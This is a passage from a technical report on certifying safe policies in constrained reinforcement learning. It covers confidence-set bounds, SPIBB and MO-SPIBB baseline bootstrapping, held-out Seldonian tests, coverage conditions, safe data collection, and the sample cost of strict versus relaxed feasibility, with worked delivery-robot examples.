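$$U_h(s,a)=2H\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h(s'\mid s,a).$$

This has the form of an extra cost for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. If $R_h(s,a)$ is a similar allowance for error in the estimated costs, then on the event that all the intervals hold,

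$$V_c^{\pi}(P)\le V_{\hat c+R+U}^{\pi}(\tilde P)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every }\tilde P\text{ in the set.}$$

The sum $\hat c+R+U$ is a pessimistic cost. Yu and colleagues point out that $\hat c+R$ alone isn't enough, because the model may underestimate how often the policy reaches high-cost states. Rarely visited state-action pairs have a high pessimistic cost even when $\hat c$ is zero.

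If the right-hand side is at most $\tau$, the policy is certified. The random event concerns only the entries of the model. When those are within their intervals, the inequality holds for every policy, including one that the operator picked after looking at the data, so no union bound over policies is necessary. The pessimistic cost is an ordinary cost function, so a planner can use it in the linear program in place of the true cost.

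A more direct method works for a single given policy. The operator works backwards from the last step and, for each state and action, chooses the transition probabilities within the intervals that maximize the remaining cost. The result is the policy's cost in the worst model of the set. It is never larger than the bound from the lemma, but the worst model depends on the policy, so this calculation doesn't yield one fixed cost function for the planner.

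### What the law of total variance saves

The extra cost $U$ is larger than necessary because it is computed as if every transition could add $H$ to the episode's cost. Two facts allow a tighter bound.

Both sets of transition probabilities sum to one, so subtracting a constant from $V_{h+1}$ changes nothing in the lemma. An error in the probabilities therefore matters only when $V_{h+1}$ varies between next states. If all possible next states have the same remaining cost, the error has no effect, even if that cost is high. Combining this with the $\sqrt{\hat P}$ in the empirical Bernstein radius, Yu and colleagues show that the main error at a step is the standard deviation of $V_{h+1}$ over the next state times a factor of order $\sqrt{SL/N_h(s,a)}$.

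Second, this standard deviation cannot be large at every step. For a fixed starting state, the law of total variance splits the variance of an episode's cost into contributions from the individual steps:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h c_h\Big]=\sum_h\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_h+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[c_h+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h]\mid s_h)\big]\Big).$$

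The first term in each step is due to the environment and the second to the policy's own random choices. Suppose a robot may, at its first step, enter a corridor where every later step costs 1. That one transition can change the remaining cost by almost $H$, but the costs after it are fixed. If instead every step has its own independent risk of costing 1, no single transition changes the remaining cost much. The sum of the variances over the episode cannot exceed the variance of a number between 0 and $H$, which is at most of order $H^2$, whereas bounding each step's variance separately by $H^2$ gives $H^3$. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of $2H^2$ for every model in the confidence set.

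By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $H$ standard deviations is at most $\sqrt{H}$ times the square root of the sum of the variances. That second factor is of order $H$, so the total error is of order $H^{1.5}$ instead of $H^2$. In Yu and colleagues' extra cost, the coefficient of the main term changes from $2H$ to $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller only when episodes are longer than 16 steps (own arithmetic). The extra cost also includes further terms.

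When the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability 1/4, its collision rate is 0.2 and the variance of its cost is 0.16. Of this variance, 0.13 comes from whether the aisle is crowded and 0.03 from the robot's random choice of route (own arithmetic). A count-based estimate can eliminate the second part if the policy is known, because the policy specifies how often the robot takes each route. This is why averaging the episode costs is not the most efficient estimate when many episodes are available, even with data from the policy itself, a result that Yin and colleagues call surprising. For the robot, the count-based estimate needs about 19% fewer episodes than averaging does (own arithmetic).

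The table compares the error in a policy's estimated cost when every state-action pair has $N$ visits at every step. It leaves out constants and logarithms. The numerical column is this report's own arithmetic, with $H=100$, $S=10$ and $N=10^6$.

| What the bound covers | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All policies, with remaining costs bounded by $H$ | $H^2\sqrt{S/N}$ | 32 |
| All policies, with the law of total variance | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{S/N}$ | 3.2 |
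| One policy fixed before the data, typical error for large $N$ | $H/\sqrt N$ | 0.1 |

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues obtain the second rate for constrained problems with the same transition probabilities at every step. They attribute its dependence on $S$ to the need for a bound that holds for all policies at once. In unconstrained problems, an analysis can focus on the optimal policy, which the Bellman equations describe, but this does not work with a budget. The third rate follows from Yin and colleagues' analysis. For a fixed policy, errors at different steps are as likely to cancel as to add up, but a search over all policies may select one for which the errors all make the estimated cost too low.

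## Certifying a first safe policy from a fixed dataset

A confidence set's guarantee holds for all policies at once, so an operator can use a fixed log to search for the safest policy without a larger allowance for sampling error. The search either finds a policy that is safe under every model in the set, finds that every policy is unsafe under every model, or is inconclusive because the log is too small.

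### Certified, infeasible or undecided

The search ignores reward, so the planner can work backwards from the last step and pick the cheapest action in each state. It does this twice, once with the worst model in the confidence set and once with the most favourable one. Let $\mathcal P_h(s,a)$ contain every next-state distribution that the intervals allow, and let $\underline c_h$ and $\overline c_h$ be the lower and upper bounds on cost. With remaining costs of zero after step $H$,

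$$\overline V_h(s)=\min_a\Big[\overline c_h(s,a)+\max_{p\in\mathcal P_h(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\overline V_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

$$\underline V_h(s)=\min_a\Big[\underline c_h(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_h(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\underline V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

To find the worst distribution, the planner ranks the next states by remaining cost and gives the expensive ones as much probability as the intervals allow. For the most favourable distribution it starts from the cheap end. Averaging the first-step values over the starting states gives $\overline C$ and $\underline C$. If the true model is in the set, the lowest expected cost of any policy lies between these two numbers, and the decision follows:

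- If $\overline C\le\tau$, the policy from the first calculation has a certificate.
- If $\underline C>\tau$, the problem is infeasible at level $1-\delta$.
- If $\underline C\le\tau<\overline C$, the log doesn't settle the question.

Both firm answers rely on the same event, so the total chance of a wrong one is at most $\delta$.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator doesn't know how often each route leads to a crowded aisle, and schedules 400 runs of each. The slow route leads to a crowded aisle 40 times and the fast route 200 times. With $\delta=0.05$ divided among four bounds, Hoeffding's inequality puts the slow route's rate between 0.026 and 0.174 and the fast route's between 0.426 and 0.574. The policy least likely to reach a crowded aisle takes the slow route, so $\underline C=0.026$ and $\overline C=0.174$ (own arithmetic). Whether the operator can certify a safe policy then depends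 on the budget.

| Budget $\tau$ | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $\overline C=0.174\le 0.2$ | Always taking the slow route has a certificate |
| 0.1 | $0.026\le 0.1<0.174$ | Undecided |
| 0.02 | $\underline C=0.026>0.02$ | Infeasible at level 0.95 |

With a budget of 0.1, more data would not help. The slow route's true cost is exactly 0.1, so the problem is feasible but has no slack, and $\overline C$ stays above the budget however narrow the interval becomes, unless the interval misses the true cost. In general, the interval has to shrink to about the size of the Slater constant $\zeta$ before the operator can certify a policy. Since the width falls as one over the square root of the number of runs, halving $\zeta$ quadruples the data needed.

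Certifying a policy and declaring the problem infeasible also require different data. The operator could certify the slow policy from runs of the slow route alone, but declaring the problem infeasible also requires enough runs of the fast route, because an untried route might have zero cost. A log from a controller that always takes the same action in each state can therefore be enough to certify that controller, but it is rarely enough to show that no safe policy exists.

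A certified policy may collect very little reward. In a gridworld experiment in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, a planner that maximised reward under the worst model learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log held the most data, instead of going to the goal. Such a policy may still be good enough as a first safe policy, since the operator can use it as the baseline for learning online.

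### Testing a candidate on held-out data

Seldonian algorithms don't need a confidence set for the whole environment. The framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues set out in 2019, lets a user specify the behaviour to avoid and the failure probability to accept. For a cost budget, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the episodes into two parts before looking at them.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate policy, by any method at all.
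3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. If the bound is at most $\tau$, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

"No solution found" may mean that no safe policy exists, that the operator chose a bad candidate, or that the second part of the dataset was too small, so it does not prove infeasibility.

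The split matters because a search favours policies that were lucky in the data. Suppose an operator has 20 candidates, each with its own 59 runs and a hazard rate very slightly above a budget of 0.05. Each candidate has a clean record with probability 0.048, which is low enough for the exact binomial test. If the operator picks a candidate with a clean record and uses that same record as the test, a wrong pass occurs whenever any of the 20 was lucky, which has probability 0.63. Testing the chosen candidate on 59 fresh runs brings the probability of a wrong pass back to 0.048 (own arithmetic). An operator who returns to step 2 after a failure and tests a new candidate on the same second part of the data has a milder form of the same problem.

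Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, built a version of this test with importance sampling. It compares the new policy with the baseline on each of $d$ objectives, testing each at level $\delta/d$. In practice, they find one candidate on the first part of the dataset and mix its action probabilities with the baseline's in ten different proportions. They test all ten mixtures and return the best one that passes, or the baseline if none does.

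Their proof covers a single policy chosen before the test, so it doesn't cover this search over ten mixtures. With $\delta=0.1$ and two objectives, each test has a level of 0.05, and the union bound over the ten mixtures only limits the failure probability to 0.5 (own arithmetic). The true probability is probably much lower, because the mixtures resemble one another. The test also treats the baseline's observed average as its true value. It uses Student's t-test because they found the empirical Bernstein bound too conservative.

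An operator can test several mixtures without dividing $\delta$ among them if the order is fixed in advance, for example from most to least cautious. The operator tests each mixture in turn at level $\delta$, stops at the first failure, and returns the last one that passed. This procedure can return an unsafe mixture only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

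Splitting the log in half widens a bound by a factor of only about 1.4. With a confidence set, the operator can use the whole log for both purposes, but by the rates given earlier, the bounds can be wider than the error for one fixed policy by a factor of order $\sqrt{HS}$. With ten states and ten steps, that factor is 10, ignoring constants (own arithmetic). In a problem with many states, an operator who has a good bound for a single policy may therefore be able to certify a candidate with a held-out test but not with the confidence set.

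### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement compares a new policy with the baseline instead of with a budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy should perform at most a small tolerance $\xi$ worse than the baseline.

A comparison can be easier than an absolute estimate. Let $Q_h^b(s,a)$ be the expected remaining reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then follows the baseline. The performance difference lemma states that

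$$V_r^{\pi}-V_r^{\pi^b}=\sum_{h,s}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_h=s)\sum_a\big(\pi_h(a\mid s)-\pi_h^b(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^b(s,a).$$

Wherever the two policies choose an action equally often, the difference in brackets is zero, and an error in $Q_h^b$ for that action does no harm. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses this by keeping the baseline's choices wherever the log is thin. It works as follows:

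1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, and fit a model to the counts.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ visits.
3. In each state, give every marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value in the fitted model.
5. Recompute the values for the new policy, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing changes.

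Suppose the baseline chooses four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last has too few visits. SPIBB leaves that action at 0.1 and gives 0.9 to the best of the other three. The procedure converges to the policy with the highest reward in the fitted model among those that copy the baseline on marked pairs.

A variant lets the new policy choose marked actions less often than the baseline does, but never more often. In the experiments, it was usually better and safer than the original method, but it has no guarantee. The baseline's performance may depend on a rarely tried action, and a few unlucky observations could lead the variant to drop it.

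The threshold $N_\wedge$ determines how much the guarantee is worth. The paper considers episodes without a fixed end, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of $H$. If $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return and every pair has at least

$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\xi^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}$$

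visits, the best policy in the fitted model is within $\xi$ of the true optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With $V_{\max}=1$, $\xi=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$, 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each pair needs about 2.05 million visits. The log would have to hold at least 205 million transitions, even if it covered the 100 pairs evenly. Most of the logarithm comes from $2^S$, because the proof applies a union bound to every subset of next states. SPIBB's own theorem allows some pairs to fall short of the threshold, but its constant is larger. It bounds the loss relative to the baseline by

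$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat V_r^{\pi}-\hat V_r^{\pi^b}\big),$$

where the last bracket is the improvement in the fitted model. Without that improvement, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 8.2 million visits to every pair on which the policy may differ from the baseline (all own arithmetic).

The experiments used thresholds between 5 and 20. For the 25-state gridworld, with $\gamma=0.95$ and a threshold of 20, the first term of the bound is about 128 (own calculation, with $\delta=0.05$). No return in that gridworld can exceed 1, so the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee at these thresholds.

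"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) treats the threshold as a setting to tune. Its experiments trained a policy on each of 100,000 simulated datasets and measured the average result of the worst 1% of runs. In the gridworld, SPIBB was at least as good as the baseline by this measure, except that it was slightly worse with low thresholds and datasets of only ten trajectories. Ordinary planning in the fitted model sometimes produced very bad policies even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the dataset contained only one or two examples of them. This is good evidence that copying the baseline prevents a common kind of failure. But an operator with a single dataset and no simulator can't repeat the tuning, and a threshold that worked in one environment isn't guaranteed to work in another.

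### When matching the baseline is enough

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind says nothing about a budget by itself. If the method limits the increase in expected cost to $\xi$, the new policy costs at most $c_b+\xi$. It is safe only if

$$\tau-c_b\ge\xi,$$

that is, if the baseline's safety margin is at least as large as the tolerance. A robot with $c_b=0.15$, a budget of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1 may end up with a cost of 0.25. If the baseline itself is over budget, the new policy can be over budget too without breaking any promise.

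The original SPIBB also has only one objective. Combining reward and cost in a weighted sum doesn't solve this, because a large gain in reward can then hide a rise in cost. Satija and colleagues therefore constrain each objective separately in their multi-objective version, MO-SPIBB. It replaces the count threshold with a gradual limit. For each pair, let $e(s,a)$ be a bound on the fitted model's error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the count. Let $\hat A_r^b(s,a)$ be the estimated gain in reward from taking action $a$ once and then following the baseline, compared with following the baseline throughout, and let $\hat A_c^b(s,a)$ be the same for cost. In each state, the new policy maximises the user's weighted sum of objectives subject to

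$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi^b(a\mid s)\big|\le\eta,$$

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_r^b(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_c^b(s,a)\le 0.$$

If $e(s,a)$ is 0.5 for two actions and $\eta$ is 0.1, the policy can move a probability of 0.1 from one to the other. The last two conditions ensure that neither objective gets worse in the fitted model, by the performance difference lemma. The theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and from every state,

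$$V_c^{\pi}(s)\le V_c^{\pi^b}(s)+\frac{\eta\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

with a matching bound for reward. Extra objectives cost almost nothing in the bound, since their number appears only inside a logarithm.

The condition on cost is stricter than a budget. At the junction, a robot that always takes the slow route can't take the fast one even occasionally, because that would raise its cost above the baseline's. With a budget of 0.2 it has a margin of 0.1, but MO-SPIBB can't spend it. For problems with a budget, Satija and colleagues suggest a different use of the same error bound. In terms of cost, it gives

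$$V_c^{\pi}\le c_b+\big(\hat V_c^{\pi}-\hat V_c^{\pi^b}\big)+\xi,$$

where the bracket is the change in cost in the fitted model. The operator bounds $c_b$ from the logged episode costs, and returns "no solution found" if the right-hand side exceeds $\tau$. If the upper bound on $c_b$ is 0.12, the estimated change is 0.03 and $\xi$ is 0.04, the total is 0.19, which is within a budget of 0.2. The failure probabilities of the two bounds have to add up to at most $\delta$.

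### What the MO-SPIBB experiments tested

The main experiment used 100 random ten-by-ten grids in which each cell was a pit with probability 0.3. The agent received a reward of 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner and −1 for any other step, and it incurred a cost of 1 for each action it took in a pit. Each baseline mixed the optimal policy with a uniformly random one, giving the optimal policy a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. Each log held 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either objective.

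With $\delta=0.1$, planning for the weighted sum alone failed often at every dataset size. Adding only the two conditions on $\hat A_r^b$ and $\hat A_c^b$ helped with large datasets but not with small ones. MO-SPIBB and the held-out test kept failure rates below 0.1, although MO-SPIBB's rate rose when $\eta$ was as large as 1. With both methods tuned on the same grid, MO-SPIBB improved more on the baseline for the same amount of data. In a smaller test with more than 16 kinds of pit, both methods became so conservative that returning the baseline was the best choice.

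The theorem doesn't explain these results. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, $\eta=0.1$ gives a tolerance of $10V_{\max}$, which is more than the largest possible difference between two policies, $2V_{\max}$ (own arithmetic). The failure rates also don't measure compliance with a budget. The environment had a budget of two steps in pits, but it was used only to compute the optimal policy from which the baselines were built. A baseline that is nine-tenths random may well exceed that budget, and a new policy that exceeds it by slightly less would still count as a success.

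Satija and colleagues also applied the method to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The cost was 10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in the patient's current state. Since the researchers could not try the policies on patients, they estimated reward and cost from held-out records with a doubly robust estimator.

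| Policy | Estimated survival score | Estimated rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (baseline) | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Maximise survival, no constraints | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| MO-SPIBB, survival as the only objective | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| MO-SPIBB, both objectives | 86.77 | 2.53 |

The unconstrained policy also made strange recommendations. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of those states, while MO-SPIBB with both objectives did so in 93. The constraints contributed little to the result in the last row, however, because maximising the equally weighted sum without them did about as well, with 87.17 and 2.41.

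None of these policies is certified. For the sepsis runs of MO-SPIBB, the researchers set $\delta$ to 1, which gives no guarantee, and tuned $\eta$ on a validation set. They warn against treating the policies as ready for intensive care.

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs to know the baseline's action probabilities to copy them. Doctors don't write these down, and an operator may have a controller's log but not its code. The natural estimate of an action's probability in a state is the fraction of logged visits to that state in which the action was taken. Satija and colleagues cite a proof by Thiago Simão and colleagues (2020) that SPIBB's bounds can be obtained with such an estimate.

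Errors in an estimated baseline affect some methods more than others. Importance sampling divides by the baseline's probabilities at every step, so the errors multiply. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a ten-step episode is 2.6 times too large (own arithmetic). A count-based model doesn't use these probabilities, so Yin and colleagues assume no knowledge of the policy that produced the data. An operator who doesn't have the baseline therefore has a strong reason to prefer a certificate from a confidence set.

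The logged episode costs give a bound on the cost of the original baseline controller, but that bound doesn't apply to a copy with estimated probabilities. If the original is no longer available, the operator has to certify the copy like any other new policy.

SPIBB's theory assumes that the baseline itself produced the data. In experiments that used data from a uniformly random policy instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

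### Which policies a log can certify

The unconstrained sepsis policy had the best estimated survival but the least evidence behind it. It chose treatments that doctors had given only 3% of the time in the same state, with about five examples per state, compared with about 138 for the doctors' most common choices. Where counts are this low, the pessimistic cost is close to its maximum, so a policy can be certified from a log only if it mostly stays on state-action pairs that appear often in the data.

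Theorists express this requirement as a condition on coverage. Let $d(s,a)$ be the fraction of the log's transitions that start with the pair $(s,a)$, and let $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the fraction of its own time that policy $\pi$ spends on that pair. The largest ratio,

$$\max_{s,a}\frac{q^{\pi}(s,a)}{d(s,a)},$$

measures how far the policy departs from the data. Suppose a controller takes the fast route in 1% of episodes. A policy that takes it with probability 1/4 has a ratio of 25, and one that always takes it has a ratio of 100 (own arithmetic).

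Yin and colleagues list the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest. Under uniform coverage, the log must contain every pair that any policy can reach. Uniform concentrability requires the ratio to be bounded for all policies at once, which makes the constant 100 in the example. Satija and colleagues object that nobody can estimate this constant in practice, and that it is infinite if the baseline never takes some action. Single-policy coverage requires the log to contain only the pairs that one optimal policy visits. The corresponding ratio, the single-policy concentrability $C^*$, is 25 in the example.

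In 2022, Chen, Zhang and Wen, in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, used this weaker condition to work out how much data a constrained problem requires. (Their definition of $C^*$ also limits the sum of the ratios.) With $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, $I$ budgets and a safety margin of $\zeta$, their algorithm finds a policy that is within all budgets and within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, with high probability, from about

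$$\frac{\min\{SA,\,S+I\}\;C^*H^6}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The minimum appears because an optimal policy needs at most $S+I$ state-action pairs. With 25 states, 4 actions and one budget, that is 26 pairs instead of 100. This count is for independent transitions. If the log is a single long trajectory, it grows by the square of the time the process takes to forget its starting point.

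They also prove that every algorithm needs at least $\min\{SA,S+I\}\,C^*H^3/\varepsilon^2$ transitions on some problem. They call their method optimal up to a factor of $H$, which is correct if the margin is a fixed fraction of $H$. In general, the two bounds differ by a factor of $H^3/\zeta^2$. With $H=10$ and $\zeta=1$, that factor is 1,000 (own arithmetic), so the bounds don't determine how much data a problem with a small margin needs.

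Their analysis requires a strictly safe policy that the log covers. They also prove that some margin is necessary. If the problem has none, then for every algorithm there is an environment in which the expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{SC^*H^3/N}$, capped at order $H$, where $N$ is the number of transitions in the log. This lower bound shrinks as the log grows but never reaches zero. The result agrees with the example of the robot whose budget equalled its lowest possible cost.

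The algorithm needs an upper limit $\psi$ on the ratio, but the operator usually doesn't know $C^*$, and the guarantee of zero violation doesn't hold if $\psi$ is below $C^*$. Chen and colleagues therefore start with a small $\psi$ and double it between runs. After each run, they use a statistical test to check whether the solution is close to a valid occupancy measure and whether its policy is safe. The procedure stops when two consecutive solutions pass and the second's reward is hardly higher than the first's. With high probability, it returns a safe policy and stops before $\psi$ exceeds $4C^*$. The reward may still fall short by more than $\varepsilon$ if $\psi$ ends below $C^*$.

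These results describe how the required amount of data grows but don't specify the constants. They can help an operator judge whether a log is likely to be adequate, but the certificate has to come from a bound computed on that log.

### Collecting more data safely

If the log doesn't settle the question, the operator can run more episodes, and these have to be safe too. SaVeR, the data-collection method by Mukherjee and colleagues, does this by keeping an account of the safety saved so far. If the fraction of the baseline's utility that it must preserve is $1-\alpha$, and cost is $H$ minus utility, the average cost after every episode may be at most

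$$\tau=c_b+\alpha\,(H-c_b).$$

With ten steps, $c_b=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the budget is 1.9 (own arithmetic). The constraint is a soft one.

Before episode $k$, the account $Z_{k-1}$ holds the sum of $\tau$ minus the pessimistic cost of each policy run so far. SaVeR chooses the next policy by three rules:

- If $Z_{k-1}<0$, it runs the baseline.
- If $Z_{k-1}\ge 0$ and $k\le\sqrt K$, it runs an exploration policy to learn what the actions cost.
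- If $Z_{k-1}\ge 0$ and $k>\sqrt K$, it runs the policy that should reduce the error of the evaluation fastest. This policy favours actions that the target policy takes often and whose results vary a lot.

The method assumes that the operator knows $c_b$ and the transition probabilities. Its main theorem covers only tree-structured environments, in which each state can be reached in just one way. The theorem concerns estimates of reward, so to get a tighter bound on cost, the operator would have to use the variation in costs instead.

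The rules still allow violations. The account starts at zero, so SaVeR runs the exploration policy in the first episode before it has saved anything. Before later episodes, it checks the account but doesn't consider the next policy's possible cost. The paper's bound on the number of episodes with a negative account includes a term that grows in proportion to the amount of data. A stricter operator could require the account to stay non-negative after subtracting the next policy's pessimistic excess over the budget. In the example above, each baseline episode adds 0.9 to the account and a policy with a pessimistic cost of 5 subtracts 3.1, so the operator would run the baseline four times first (own arithmetic).

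Mukherjee and colleagues' example of an environment where no rule is both safe and efficient has one state and three actions. The baseline action costs 0.5, the second costs $0.5-\alpha$ and the third costs 1. The third action's reward has a variance of 0.25, against 0.001 for each of the others, so it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty about a policy that uses it. If the target policy chooses the three actions equally often, the ideal plan would spend 89% of the runs on the third action. With $\alpha=0.1$, safety requires at least three runs of the second action or nine of the baseline for each run of the third, which limits the third action to a quarter of the data (own arithmetic).

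## Tightening the constraint so that the returned policy is safe

A learner that can practise in a simulator, or somewhere a collision does little harm, can gather data freely, and only the policy it returns has to be safe. The obvious method is to estimate the model and solve the linear program as if the estimates were exact. This often gives an unsafe policy, because the best policy usually uses the whole budget and leaves no margin for estimation error. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the slow route's crowding rate as 0.09 instead of 0.1, and its estimate for the fast route is exact. With a budget of 0.2, the planner takes the fast route with probability 0.268, and the true expected cost is 0.207 (own arithmetic).

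### Three ways to leave room for error

The planner can use the pessimistic cost derived earlier, which raises the cost estimate for state-action pairs with little data. Any policy that meets the budget under this pessimistic cost is certified safe. But if every policy has to pass through rarely tried state-action pairs, the planner finds no policy that meets the budget.

Another option is to keep the plain estimates and lower the budget from $\tau$ to $\tau-\Delta$. In the robot example, $\Delta=0.02$ reduces the probability of the fast route to 0.22 and the true cost to 0.188 (own arithmetic). The returned policy is safe if the model underestimates its cost by at most $\Delta$. But $\Delta$ does not depend on how many observations the policy relies on, so the guarantee needs a separate proof that the error is at most $\Delta$, which usually requires a minimum amount of data.

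A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ weights cost more heavily. The planner maximises $V_r^{\pi}-\lambda V_c^{\pi}$ with no budget, so it can again work backwards from the last step. But a fixed multiplier doesn't guarantee any particular cost. For the robot, the fast route is worth $1-0.5\lambda$ and the slow route $0.4-0.1\lambda$. The planner always goes fast if $\lambda$ is below 1.5, at a cost of 0.5, and always goes slow if it is above 1.5. At 1.5 every mix of the two routes is equally good, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the planner prefer the best policy, which goes fast a quarter of the time.

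Primal-dual algorithms deal with this by adjusting the multiplier over many rounds. In each round, they compute the best policy for the current $\lambda$, subtract the budget from that policy's estimated cost, multiply the difference by a step size $\eta$, and add the result to $\lambda$. For the robot, a round with the fast policy raises $\lambda$ by $0.3\eta$ and a round with the slow policy lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so when $\lambda$ is near 1.5, one round is fast for every three that are slow. The algorithm returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the computed policies at random and follows it for the episode, so the robot goes fast in about a quarter of episodes.

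Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, bound this procedure's error in the estimated model. The algorithm keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and a cap $U$. If $U$ exceeds the optimal multiplier, after enough rounds the mixture's reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best, and its cost is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ over the budget given to the planner. If the cap is too low, the penalty never becomes heavy enough. With $U=1$, for example, the robot would go fast in every round. Even with a good cap, a small violation remains, so for strict safety Vaswani and colleagues also lower the budget by $\Delta$, which has to cover both the estimation error and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

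A mixture policy is also safe only on average over the random draw. An operator who draws one policy from the robot's mixture and installs it permanently has a one-in-four chance of installing the policy with a cost of 0.5. The expected cost of each episode is within budget only if the operator draws a policy again before every episode.

### The price of a lower budget

Lowering the budget excludes some good policies. To bound the lost reward, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the original budget and $\pi_c$ the cheapest policy, whose cost is $\tau-\zeta$ by the definition of the Slater constant. Mix them by following $\pi_c$ with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. Since costs mix linearly, the mixture's cost is at most

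$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)\tau+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}(\tau-\zeta)=\tau-\Delta,$$

so it meets the lower budget. Its reward falls short of the best by

$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_c}\big)\le\frac{H\Delta}{\zeta},$$

because no two policies differ by more than $H$ in reward. The best policy under the lower budget is at least as good as this mixture, so its loss is no larger. With $\Delta=0.1$, $\zeta=0.5$ and $H=10$, the mixture follows the cheapest policy a fifth of the time, and the loss is at most 2 per episode.

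The bound can be much larger than the actual loss in reward when the lowest-cost policy also earns a decent reward. With $\Delta=0.02$, the robot's bound is $2\times0.02/0.1=0.4$, but its best reward only drops from 0.55 to 0.52 (own arithmetic).

When $\Delta=\zeta$, only the minimum-cost policies are feasible. When $\Delta>\zeta$, the tightened problem is infeasible, because even the minimum cost, $\tau-\zeta$, exceeds $\tau-\Delta$. Estimation error can make the planner's problem infeasible even when $\Delta$ is slightly below $\zeta$, so the theorems require $\Delta$ to be smaller than $\zeta$ by some margin. Vaswani and colleagues require $\Delta<\zeta/2$ and an estimate of the minimum-cost policy's cost that is accurate to within $\zeta/2-\Delta$.

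### Relaxed and strict feasibility

How much data a learner needs depends on whether a small violation is acceptable. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy must satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V_r^{\pi}\ge V_r^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_c^{\pi}\le\tau+\varepsilon.$$

Under strict feasibility, the second condition becomes $V_c^{\pi}\le\tau$. Using the same $\varepsilon$ for reward and cost is convenient but can obscure how large a violation is relative to the budget. With a budget of $\tau=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a relaxed guarantee allows a cost 50% over budget.

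The most recent result for learning from episodes is by Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes for relaxed feasibility and }\ \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ for strict feasibility.}$$

The ratio is $H^2/\zeta^2$. With $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.5$, strict feasibility takes 400 times as many episodes.

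The mixing argument explains this factor. If an operator runs the relaxed algorithm with a budget of $\tau-\Delta$ and an accuracy of $\Delta$, the returned policy costs at most $\tau$. Its reward is within $\Delta$ of the best under the lower budget, which is within $H\Delta/\zeta$ of the original best. To keep the total loss below $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ has to be about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, which takes $SAH^3/\Delta^2=SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes (own derivation). Strict feasibility requires more episodes because the learner has to know the cost $H/\zeta$ times more precisely than the reward.

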